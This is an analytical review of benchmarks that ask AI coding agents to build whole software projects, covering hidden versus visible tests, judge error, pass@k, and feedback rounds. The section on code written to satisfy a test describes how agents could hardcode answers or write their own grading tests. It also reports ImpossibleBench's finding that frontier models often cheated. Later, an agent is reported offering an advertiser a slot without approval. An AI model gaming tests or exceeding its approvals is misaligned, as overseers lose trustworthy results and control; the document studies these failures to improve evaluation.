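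Ding and colleagues suspect the tests are to blame. NL2Repo-Bench uses the original projects' own tests, which may check details that the description leaves open, as some SWE-bench tests do. This is plausible, but they infer it from the smaller projects and shorter runs, and they have an interest in showing that their own benchmark is better. The NL2Repo-Bench team also tried to prevent such mismatches by having an engineer examine failures and correct the descriptions. In E2E-SWE, an AI judge attributed at least one failure to the task in 3.9% of the attempts it checked.

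The choice of projects matters too. Yang and colleagues deliberately based Zero2Repo's first 11 tasks on well-known software that the models had very likely seen in training, so they expect higher scores on these tasks than on unfamiliar projects. But recalling code doesn't guarantee success. In 30 E2E-SWE tasks, more than half of Claude Fable 5's code closely reproduced the original project's, and its success rate on them was almost the same as on the other tasks.

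The best ProjDevBench and RepoGenesis scores come from models released in 2025, while the E2E-SWE and Zero2Repo scores come from models released in 2026. The 88.2% on Zero2Repo is the newest top score in the table, but it is based on only 17 projects, each run once.

### Is building a project a separate skill?

Success rates fall when the task grows from one function to a whole project. ClassEval, a benchmark that asks for a group of related functions, gave early evidence of this. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) reports that all 11 models tested on ClassEval did worse on the whole group than on the functions one at a time. But a lower score doesn't prove that the larger task needs a different skill.

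*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because its function, file and project tasks all come from the same 58 open-source projects. The best methods produced correct code for 71.7% of the functions, 76.7% of the files and 31.0% of the projects. Files scored higher than functions, probably because the file tests included coding agents, which can run and repair their work, while the function tests used simpler methods. The three figures therefore come from different systems as well as different tasks.

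Simple arithmetic could explain much of the drop. The average project in PolyCodeEval has 2,464 lines and the average function 29, so a project is about as long as 85 functions. If a system got 98.6% of functions right, and its errors were independent, the chance of getting all 85 right would be

0.986⁸⁵ ≈ 0.30,

or about 30%. A system that is very good at functions would fail most projects without lacking any special skill in design or planning.

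Generated projects that built successfully usually passed most of their tests, which suggests that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation for the failures. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should concentrate on build settings, dependencies and interfaces. Yet agents did not consistently do better when they also received a skeleton with the files, interfaces and build settings, so choosing a structure is probably not the main difficulty.

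*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) tests the same models and methods on HumanEval and on 46 web projects. Most did well on HumanEval but met only 30% to 50% of the requirements in the projects. MetaGPT had scored high on HumanEval with an earlier model, but with GPT-4o it met none of the project requirements, while a single prompt to GPT-4o met 46%. The problem seems to be MetaGPT's way of working, because GPT-4o could write much of the required code without it.

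One way to test whether the two abilities are separate is to check whether models that do well on small tasks also do well on large ones. *From Repositories to Training Environments* gives scores for 12 existing models on both NL2Repo-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench tasks are repairs to existing code, so they don't directly test function-level skill, but the changes are much smaller than a whole project. The two sets of scores have a strong correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, though the exact value is uncertain with only 12 models.

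We would expect a strong link if both benchmarks mostly measure general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, meaning that models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at the others.

Whole-project scores still help distinguish the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% and 96.0% on the repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but 56.8% and 75.3% on NL2Repo-Bench. This is partly because both models are close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, so a harder set of small tasks might also separate them.

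*From Repositories to Training Environments* trained a small model on thousands of examples in which an agent rebuilds a project from a description. The model's score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, just above GPT-5.5's 45.1%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 65.8% to 72.2%, still ten points behind GPT-5.5. Practice on whole projects therefore improved something that the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified hardly measure. This could be planning and fitting files together, or familiarity with the format, because the training tasks closely resemble those in NL2Repo-Bench. Testing the model on a benchmark with a different kind of project and description would help to distinguish these explanations.

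## Does passing the tests mean that the requirements are met?

A test plan covers only some of the requirements in a requirements document, so a program can pass every criterion without meeting all of them. The risk is greater if the agent can read the plan while it works, because the plan shows which requirements will be tested.

Before writing any code, PRDBench's agents can see in the test plan which commands the judge will run and what output it will expect. In the first-round prompt, Fu and colleagues tell the agent to implement every function in the requirements document and to follow the test plan, so that its interfaces "fully comply with the testing specifications".

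A PRDBench score therefore reflects both how well an agent interprets requirements and how well it builds to a known test plan. Suppose the expense tracker's requirements document requires only that the program reject invalid amounts. An agent given only the document has to decide whether zero is invalid, how to handle text such as "twelve", and what message to show. If the test plan includes a test that enters -5 and expects "Amount must be positive", an agent with the plan knows how to handle negative amounts. If no criterion covers zero, ignoring that case doesn't lower the agent's score.

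This is still a realistic kind of programming, since customers and developers often agree on acceptance tests before work begins. But someone who has only a requirements document will probably get weaker results than the score suggests.

PACE-Bench gives agents a requirements document and a company's existing code, but not the 750 points that the judge will check. Some of those points follow directly from the document's wording, while agents have to infer others from its purpose. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* reports that eight models averaged 75.0 out of 100 on tasks where less than a quarter of the points required inference, and 56.8 where more than half did. Scores fell for all eight models as the share of inferred points rose. The length of the document, the number of points and the size of the change had almost no relationship with the score. The tasks differ in other ways, so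 inference may not explain the whole 18-point gap. A visible test plan states in advance many of the points that agents would otherwise have to infer.

### The trial without fixed interfaces

Fu and colleagues fixed the interfaces so that the same ready-made tests could run on every program. Because developers usually have more freedom than this, they also tried a "free development" mode. The agents received only the requirements document and designed their own interfaces, which had to let a user reach every function from the command line. The judge then had to read each program and rewrite the tests to fit it.

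In the first version of the paper, the agents ranked in much the same order without fixed interfaces as with them, but their scores were closer together. The variance fell from 0.028 to 0.011, which means the standard deviation fell from about 17 percentage points to about 10.

One explanation is that some agents are especially good at following a test plan and lose this advantage when the plan disappears. But mistakes by the judge could produce the same pattern. Suppose that an agent truly meets a share *p* of the criteria, and that the judge gets a share *e* of its verdicts wrong at random. The agent's expected score is then

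p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If rewriting the tests causes the judge to get an additional fraction *e* of its verdicts wrong, the difference between any two agents' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. In the trial, the standard deviation of the scores fell to √(0.011 / 0.028) ≈ 0.63 of its former value, which corresponds to an *e* of about 0.19. An additional 19% of wrong verdicts would therefore make the scores converge this much even if the agents performed exactly as before.

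In the later version, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that having the judge both adapt the tests and score the program can add noise. A failed criterion might mean that the program is faulty or that the judge rewrote the test badly, and readers can't tell which from the score. They kept the fixed interfaces for their main results and offer the free mode as a starting point for further research.

But fixed interfaces don't require visible tests. PRDBench could hide its tests and give the agent only the names of commands and functions, as Zero2Repo does. The agent would learn that the tracker needs a `report march` command, but not which expenses the judge will enter or what total it expects.

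*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes another solution. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. For open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the tests or the program's code so that details such as function names match, and the tests are then run as usual. The model can still make a bad adaptation, but it doesn't decide whether the output is right. A person can also inspect the adapted test separately from its result, which would help with the problem in PRDBench's free mode.

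### Code written to satisfy a test

An agent that can see a test can write code that passes it without meeting the requirement. In PRDBench's warehouse task, for example, the unit test accepts any central point inside a box about the size of the province. A function that always returns the same point in that box would pass, whatever the spreadsheet contains. The judge is unlikely to catch this, because it is told to rely on the test result for unit tests and not to check the code's logic. Similarly, a program could print the epidemic formula and the answer 0.5 as fixed text.

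File comparisons have a similar weakness. PRDBench's evaluation material appears to include the reference files that show what the output should look like. If the agent can open these files, it could write a program that copies the reference chart instead of drawing one. The judge deletes any existing output file before it runs the program, so the agent cannot submit a finished chart, but a program that copies the chart when it runs would get around this. The judge might still detect the copying, because it sometimes has to read the source code to find where the program saved the file.

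In one PRDBench sample, the agent may have written the test used to grade it. The criterion for the Huffman coding program runs a test from `src/tests/`, inside the folder where agents deliver their code, and gives full points because the test passes. An agent could meet such a criterion with a test that checks nothing. FrontierCode guards against this by running the agent's new tests on the original, unrepaired code, where they must fail. A project that starts from an empty folder has no faulty original, but an evaluator could plant faults in the finished program and see whether the agent's tests find them.

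These examples show what PRDBench's rules allow, not what agents did. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether any agent did the same, because a fixed answer gets the same two points as a real calculation.

Other tasks provide direct evidence that agents take such shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changed coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass the tests. In the expense tracker, for example, the description might require a total of 10 for expenses of 4 and 6, while the test expects 11. An agent that follows the description fails, so any agent that passes must have broken the rules, such as by adding a special case for that input or altering the test. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat. Frontier models cheated frequently, and the stronger ones generally did so more often.

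The rates in *ImpossibleBench* can't be applied to PRDBench, because an agent has less reason to cheat when it can pass honestly, and because the models tested date from 2025. PRDBench's instructions also differ from normal practice. A careful programmer would ask the customer about a test that contradicts the requirements, but the agent in PRDBench may not ask questions and is told to comply with the test plan. If it follows such a test, it is arguably doing what it was instructed to do.

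Benchmark designers in 2026 tested their own scoring for this weakness. For each FrontierCode task, the task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution. Lu, Pan and colleagues also ask Devin to look for more tricks. The PACE-Bench team submitted changes that had the expected names in the expected places but left the code under them empty. These scored 4 out of 100, and none of their points counted as fully met. Both checks test how easily a benchmark can be fooled, but they don't measure how often agents try to fool it.

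Hidden tests remove the most direct shortcut, because an agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. PRDBench could hold back a second set of inputs for each criterion. The visible test plan might check March's total, for example, and a hidden test might check April's. A program that passed only the first would probably contain a special case or a fault that the visible test missed. Comparing the two scores across all 50 projects would show how much of each system's result depends on seeing the tests.

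### Tasks in the training data

A model may also have trained on programs that solve much the same problem as a benchmark task. Some of PRDBench's tasks come from university course projects that are public on GitHub, and models train on large amounts of public code.

A student's original code wouldn't pass PRDBench's tests unchanged, because the benchmark's interfaces come from newly written skeletons with different commands and function names. A model that had memorized the code would have to adapt it, but could still avoid much of the work on a difficult algorithm that other models would have to work out.

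PRDBench's files are now public too, so a model trained after their release may have seen the exact documents and test plans. Seeing a plan in training adds little because PRDBench's agents can read it anyway, though this would be the main danger for most benchmarks. Complete solutions are a greater concern, since later models may learn from high-scoring programs if researchers publish them. A company could also train its model directly on the 50 tasks. A newer model's higher score could then come partly from having seen the tasks or their solutions.

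The size of this effect is hard to predict, since reproducing the original code gave no clear advantage on E2E-SWE. A better check for PRDBench would be to write new projects by the same method, keep them private, and see whether scores drop more on them for newer models than for older ones.

Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private for this reason, although it lets other companies submit their models for evaluation. So outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair. OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading the task descriptions and tests, which nobody outside Cognition and its contributors can do for FrontierCode. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

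### Finished parts that users can't reach

Even when tests are hidden and tasks are unfamiliar, the tests may not cover every requirement. Suppose a company asks for an export command in its existing expense tracker. An agent writes a working export function but never adds `export` to the program's list of commands. A unit test that calls the function directly will pass, even though users can't reach the feature.

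Problems of this kind are common in PACE-Bench. Its median reference solution changes 1,465 lines across 15 files, which is much larger than a typical SWE-bench repair. The judge assigns every lost point to one of four causes. Two of these, partly built features and features not connected to the rest of the product, account for 72.0% of the lost credit across eight models. Six of the models lost more credit to partly built features, while GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max lost more to unconnected ones.

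GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 78.1 out of 100, but completed only six tasks. A task counts as complete if it scores at least 95 and no point is missing altogether, so a few minor points may be only partly met.

PACE-Bench can find a missing connection because its judge inspects the code instead of depending on a fixed set of unit tests. The judge searches the changed code for the new feature, follows function calls to see whether the rest of the program uses it, and compares this evidence with the requirement. It accepts solutions that differ from the original developers' as long as they do the same thing.

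The PACE-Bench judge reads the code but doesn't run the finished product, because rebuilding a company's services and data for every task would cost too much. Code that looks complete could earn credit even if it crashes when a customer uses it. PRDBench's judge would detect the crash, but might give full points to a function that users can't reach.

Human approval doesn't guarantee that every requirement is met either. PACE-Bench scored the solutions that the company had originally accepted, and they averaged 98.35. Experts examined the lost points and confirmed that the accepted solutions omitted details the documents explicitly required.

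### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A program that does everything its users need may still be hard to change. PRDBench's prompt specifies a "clear and maintainable" structure, but the benchmark's criteria mostly check whether commands, functions and files produce the expected results. A tracker with all its code in one 2,000-line file could score as well as one that sensibly separates storage, reports and commands.

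When someone proposes a change to an existing project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, usually reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the official version. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well this decision agrees with SWE-bench's automatic tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches from five models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written the patches.

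The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that had been merged into the real projects years earlier, and accepted only about 68% of them. Reviewers disagree with each other, and a project's standards change, so some of the rejected AI patches were probably good enough too. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

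After this adjustment, the scores based on maintainers' decisions were still 24 points lower on average than those from the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which many users would never notice. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. In these cases, the tests missed a fault in the program's behaviour, even though the agents couldn't see the tests and so couldn't write code to fit them.

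METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a normal one. But it was also stricter, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after the first review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the share of unacceptable patches may have changed since then.

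METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. OpenAI found many flawed cases, but it looked only at cases its model struggled with, and METR's review covered only three projects, so the two findings may not conflict.

The gap may be wider for larger tasks. The human patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier study by METR (2025) used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but when METR's staff reviewed some of its solutions, none was ready to merge as it stood. That study used one model, few tasks and different reviewers, so it can't establish a trend. But whole projects are even larger, and more code means more behavior that the tests might not cover.

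### Making the maintainer's judgment part of the score

FrontierCode tries to build this kind of review into a benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less serious points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

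One task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that handles every warning in a C++ program. The maintainer wants every line of a multi-line warning to go through it. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and wrote the rest directly to the screen's error output. The user sees the same message either way, so a test that compares the output can't detect the difference. But if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

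This is an example of a fault that does no harm at first but causes trouble later. It is less clear whether it should reduce the score to zero. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, so another maintainer might have merged the solution and fixed the remaining lines afterwards.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the benchmark with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 51.8% on all 150. These sets overlap, so if each score is a simple average over its tasks, the model scored about 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% that heads Cognition's results therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the general quality of the model's code. Newer models have since come out, so even the 51.8% probably understates what agents can do now.

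Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the level with the best average. It also calculates that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks. In one part of the article, this figure is a comparison with SWE-bench Pro that counts only wrong solutions that pass, while elsewhere it covers all misjudged solutions. The result is encouraging, but nobody can reproduce it without the private tasks.

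PACE-Bench takes a more cautious approach by reporting code quality separately from the main score. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Codex harness scored 76.8 for meeting requirements and the common harness scored 78.1, but Codex scored 78.2 for code architecture, ten points more than the common harness. A company that expects to maintain the software for years might reasonably choose Codex despite its slightly lower functional score. With separate scores, the company can weigh this tradeoff itself, whereas a blocker builds the weighting into the benchmark in advance.

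### From benchmark scores to everyday work

PACE-Bench offers some evidence that its measurements are useful in practice. Engineers used the results to improve their company's harness, whose average score with the same model rose from 59.4 to 63.0 over three releases. During the wider rollout, the monthly median share of AI-written code that developers kept rose from 65% to 86%. A gain of less than four points on the benchmark seems too small to explain that increase, and there was no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

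Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. The first round had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

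A second round in November 2026 included newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to stick with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

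Few of these tasks resemble building a program from a requirements document, and all of them come from one organisation with its own expectations, so the results can't be used to correct a PRDBench score. But a model that rates its own work above better work is poorly suited to finding what a test plan has left out, and two systems with equal benchmark scores may need very different amounts of human correction before their output is usable.

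## What does a single attempt without feedback measure?

People who use AI systems for programming usually look at the first version, ask for changes and let the system try again. Most project-level benchmarks score the first version. Researchers and companies often call such a test "one-shot", but the word can refer to four separate restrictions:

- The user sends one prompt at the start and nothing afterwards.
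- The system builds each project in one run, and the resulting program counts.
- The agent can't ask the user what an unclear requirement means.
- The agent gets no score report, so it can't find out from the judge which criteria it failed and then repair them.

A benchmark can impose some of these restrictions without the others. In PRDBench's first round, Fu and colleagues send one prompt, which tells the agent "Do not ask any intermediate questions", and the judge reports nothing until the program is finished. (In research on language models, "one-shot" can also mean that the prompt contains one worked example, which is unrelated to these restrictions.)

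An agent can test and rewrite its program ten times during a run, and the run is still a single attempt as long as the agent receives no verdict from the benchmark's judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness spent an average of 33 minutes on each PRDBench project. A multi-agent system can also review its own work within a single attempt, and its supervisor can send work back any number of times. Yu and colleagues believe that the supervisor's approvals in OneManCompany keep one agent's mistakes from spreading.

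Benchmarks also differ in how much feedback an agent can get during an attempt "without feedback." PRDBench's agents can run many of the judge's checks themselves, while agents on a benchmark with hidden tests have to write their own.

### PRDBench's second round

In the second round, each agent receives its own code, the requirements document, the test plan and the judge's report from the first round. The prompt tells it to find the items that lost points and fix them. The judge then scores the revised program.

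In the March 2026 version of the paper, this reversed the order of two leading systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness fell from 69.19% to 56.40%, while Claude Code rose from 56.65% to 70.25%.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems make repairs. They think the companies' own harnesses make small changes that keep the existing program intact, while a minimal harness leaves more to the model, which may restructure the whole project. In the second round, Claude Code changed an average of 207 lines per project, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness changed an average of 1,247 lines in programs that had averaged about 3,000.

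A large repair could lower a score. Suppose the tracker's report omits one category, and the agent renames a function while reorganising `report.py` to fix this. The report is now right, but every unit test that calls the old name scores 0.

The number of changed lines doesn't predict the outcome very well, though. Kimi K2, also in the minimal harness, changed 1,254 lines and gained 15.65 points. The older set of results fits the explanation even less:

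| System | Lines changed in second round | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 31 | −3.90 |
| Codex | 101 | −5.99 |
| Claude Code | 113 | +8.93 |
| Claude, minimal harness | 286 | +3.57 |
| Gemini CLI | 546 | +5.24 |
| GPT-5, minimal harness | 774 | +4.34 |
| Qwen3-Coder, minimal harness | 917 | +9.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal harness | 1,579 | +1.72 |

The only two systems that lost points had made the smallest changes. Fu and colleagues found that Codex's repairs had made its interfaces inconsistent, which can happen after editing only a few lines. All four models in the minimal harness improved, and Fu and colleagues concluded at the time that minimal agents debugged more steadily. The later results contradict that conclusion for the strongest model.

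The starting score probably matters too, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had many passing criteria to lose, while Kimi K2 started at about 20% and had many faults left to repair. The kind of fault also matters. In the older results, most agents did not fix their failed unit tests even when they had the report. Fu and colleagues point out that an agent has to read the test's code to understand such a failure, whereas for the other two types of criterion it can compare the actual output with the expected one.

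A more serious limit is that the same judge writes the feedback and gives the final score. The judge agrees with people on more than 90% of criteria, which could still leave two wrong verdicts in a project with 25 criteria. If the judge misses a total that the tracker prints, the agent may move the total to where the judge will find it and gain two points for a program that is no better. If the judge passes a faulty feature, the report gives the agent no reason to check it again. The second-round score therefore depends partly on how well the agent adapts to this judge. Using a different judge for the final score, or hidden tests, would show how much of the gain is real.

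A second round also gives the agent a second session of work. Claude Code used 6.5 million input tokens per project in the first round and another 6.7 million in the second. To measure the report's effect, researchers would need a control group of agents that got the extra session but no report.

### Success at least once, or every time

A system can also try a project several times from scratch, without any feedback. Suppose it builds the tracker five times, each time in an empty folder, and three of the five programs pass every criterion. Its single-run success rate is 60%. But someone who plans to run it twice might want to know the chance that at least one program works, or the chance that both do.

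The first of these is called pass@k, where *k* is the number of runs. Chen and colleagues estimate it from a larger number of runs, *n*, of which *c* succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The chance that all *k* runs succeed, often written pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in jobs such as customer service:

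pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, *n* is 5, *c* is 3 and *k* is 2. If the successful runs are A, B and C and the failures are D and E, ten pairs are possible. Only the pair DE contains no success, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Both runs succeed in three pairs (AB, AC and BC), so pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. The same five runs therefore score 30%, 60% or 90%, depending on whether the measure is pass^2, the success rate of a single run, or pass@2.

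Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@2 as 1 − (1 − 0.6)², which gives 84%, produces a biased estimate. This formula treats the five runs as if they were drawn with replacement, so the same failed run can be drawn twice. The equivalent formula for pass^2 gives 36%, which is too high because the same successful run can be drawn twice.

Both measures also depend on how the successes are spread across projects. Suppose two systems each complete about 30 of 50 projects in a single run. The first always completes the same 30 and never the other 20, so its pass@2 and pass^2 are both 60%. The second has a 60% chance on every project, so its pass@2 is 84% and its pass^2 is 36%. A company could rely on the first system for certain kinds of project, while the second might fail on any of them. One run per project can't distinguish the two systems. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical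 Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates the measures for each task before averaging them. Applying the formulas to the overall 60% would give both systems the same scores.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume each run starts with nothing carried over from earlier runs. PRDBench's second round starts from the first round's code and report, so Claude Code's 70.25% is not a pass@2 score and shouldn't be compared with one.

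Pass@k is useful to a user only if somebody can tell which program works. Chen and colleagues describe it as picking the best of *k* samples with the help of an oracle that already has the tests. They gave a version of Codex extra training on standalone functions, and it solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability, without using the tests, the choice was correct for only 44.5% of the problems, so most of the gain from 100 samples depended on having the tests.

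If an agent works unattended and a failure does harm, pass^k is a better guide than pass@k. One task in *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated company, makes the agent the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast has displaced a local show, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule and deal with an advertiser. The model Astra 6.2 max did the task three times. It did everything right in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser a replacement slot without the required approval. Its pass@3 on this task is therefore 100%, and its pass^3 is 0%.

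A published pass@1 score, the success rate for single attempts, can come from one run per task or from an average over many runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report only pass@1, often from one run, and few state how many runs they used.

### Agents that may ask questions

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents ask the user for clarification. Two of its authors also worked on PRDBench. For each of 480 open-source projects in 12 languages, the team wrote a detailed requirements document, averaging 6,764 tokens, then reduced it to a vague request, averaging 276. The agent may ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, a language model that can only give answers from a prepared list of the missing details. This restriction is meant to stop it from inventing requirements or giving away code.

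Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the test cases. Each model got between 1 and 13 of the 480 projects completely right.

The missing information explains only part of this. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the missing details, compared with 69.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but scored a point lower. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng, Huang and colleagues tried adding all the prepared answers to the vague request before work began. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original detailed document. The answers contained essentially the same information as the document, but as a list of fragments that the agents had trouble turning into a coherent program.

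Allowing more questions didn't always help. On the smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the test cases with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. At 24 it obtained more of the missing details than at 16, but more of its questions also got no useful answer. The three-point drop could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the benefit levels off.

Giving the agent tests it could run made a much larger difference. Some of the prepared answers contain example inputs and their correct outputs. When the team also put these examples in the agent's folder as runnable files, GLM-5.1's score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it uncovered slightly fewer details by asking. The agent could now check its program immediately instead of piecing a test together from the user's replies. PRDBench's agents have ready-made tests from the start. If those tests help as much as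 the runnable examples did, PRDBench's first-round scores would be far lower without them, even with the same requirements documents and no score report in either case.

### Resubmissions and twelve-hour runs

ProjDevBench gives agents feedback while they work. After each submission, an agent learns whether its program gave wrong answers, crashed or ran too slowly, and can then submit a repaired version. Lu and colleagues recorded an average of about five or six submissions per run. A ProjDevBench score is therefore one-shot only in the sense that each agent gets one run per problem, since that run includes several rounds of feedback.

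Among the 20 problems, those that took more tokens tended to get lower scores. The correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that more tokens always came with a lower score. This doesn't mean that the extra work did harm, because hard problems both take longer and end in lower scores. The pattern would appear even if every additional turn improved the program a little.

Measuring the effect of more time requires following the same agent on the same task. ByteDance's research group Seed did this on a large scale in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks, 36 of them in software engineering. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and can repeatedly submit its work to a judge with hidden tests, which returns scores or error messages. Each model had three runs per task. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, while GPT-5.5 rose from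 36.8 to 48.4. All five models in the comparison kept the same rank throughout.

The models' ranks could change with more time on individual tasks. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* files list scores for the 51 public tasks, one of which is to rewrite the version-control program Git in Zig. On that task, Claude Opus 4.8 had 22.0 points after two hours and 23.1 after twelve, while GLM-5.1 went from 12.0 to 23.5.

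A score could rise over 12 hours simply because the model gets many tries. To check this, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each totaling 12 hours. One continuous run scored 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. Keeping the earlier work and its lessons therefore added about seven points compared with starting again. The judge gave feedback in both cases, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone.

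EdgeBench counts the best version so far, so a bad repair doesn't lower the agent's score. In one 12-hour run on a physics task, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised the best score noticeably. PRDBench scores whatever the agent hands in after the second round. If PRDBench had counted the better of the two versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have fallen below 69.19%. An agent on PRDBench therefore has to detect when it has made things worse, which the hidden judge does for it on EdgeBench. EdgeBench also shares PRDBench's problem with feedback, because the judge that scores hundreds of submissions also sets the final score. An agent could gradually fit its work to the hidden tests without seeing them.

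ByteDance Seed states that these curves do not reflect how well an agent solves a task in one shot. In one experiment, its researchers picked 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 had similar scores at their first attempt, about 7 points on average. Over the next two hours, GPT-5.5 gained roughly eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, which is about seven months older. A benchmark that stopped at the first submission would have rated the two models about equal on these tasks. The gap will usually be smaller, because the researchers chose tasks with similar first scores, but a first attempt can miss a large difference between models.

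### Why single attempts are still useful

One reason to use single attempts is that they take less running time. At 33 minutes per project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness took about 28 hours to run all 50 PRDBench projects, while EdgeBench's main experiment takes more than 4,800 hours per model. With single attempts, a research group on a limited budget can test many more systems or repeat each test several times.

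Single attempts are also easier to repeat under the same conditions, since every system receives only the same starting documents. Feedback differs between systems because their first programs differ. A simulated user adds more variation. When Peng, Huang and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, GLM-5.1's score on the same 50 projects ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%. The score was lowest with the user model that had passed on the most missing details. Real people would presumably vary at least as much, and they would get tired or learn from one project to the next.

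The agent also gets no human help. If an experienced programmer answered its questions and pointed out its mistakes, the finished program would reflect the programmer's skill as well as the agent's. Lu and colleagues argue that testing without human feedback isolates what the agent can do from start to finish, but they acknowledge that many people don't work with these tools this way.

How much this omission matters depends on the user. Someone who can't read code and wants a working expense tracker may be able to say little more about the first version than that it doesn't work, so the single-attempt score is close to what they will experience. A software company whose programmers check every change and send back a list of faults would learn more from PRDBench's second round, where the Claude system that had done worse in the first round did better than the other.

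## How much of a difference between two scores is measurement error?

A system's PRDBench score would change if the judge scored the same programs again, if the benchmark used 50 different projects, or if the agents attempted the projects again, even though the system itself would be no better or worse. A gap between two systems' scores is evidence that one system is better only if it is larger than the gaps these changes could produce by themselves.

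### Errors by the judge

Fu and colleagues compared their first judge's scores with those of two people on 16 programs, each from a different project. The judge gave the same score as the people on 230 of 282 criteria, or 81.56%. On 43 of the other 52, the judge gave full points where the people gave none, or the reverse. Agreement ranged from 0% on some projects to 100% on others. Fu and colleagues think one early mistake could distort the judge's later verdicts on the same project.

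The judge did worst on unit tests (79.44% agreement), although it only has to run a script and check whether the test passed. So many of its mistakes probably came from running the programs badly rather than from difficult judgments.

Fu and colleagues made PRDJudge, the judge in the revised version, by fine-tuning (further training) a small Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion parameters. Each training example was a trajectory, a record of the files the judge opened, the commands it ran and the score it gave in one evaluation. They narrowed 2,147 trajectories to 1,742 and then to 911. Eight people scored programs to provide the human verdicts for training and testing.

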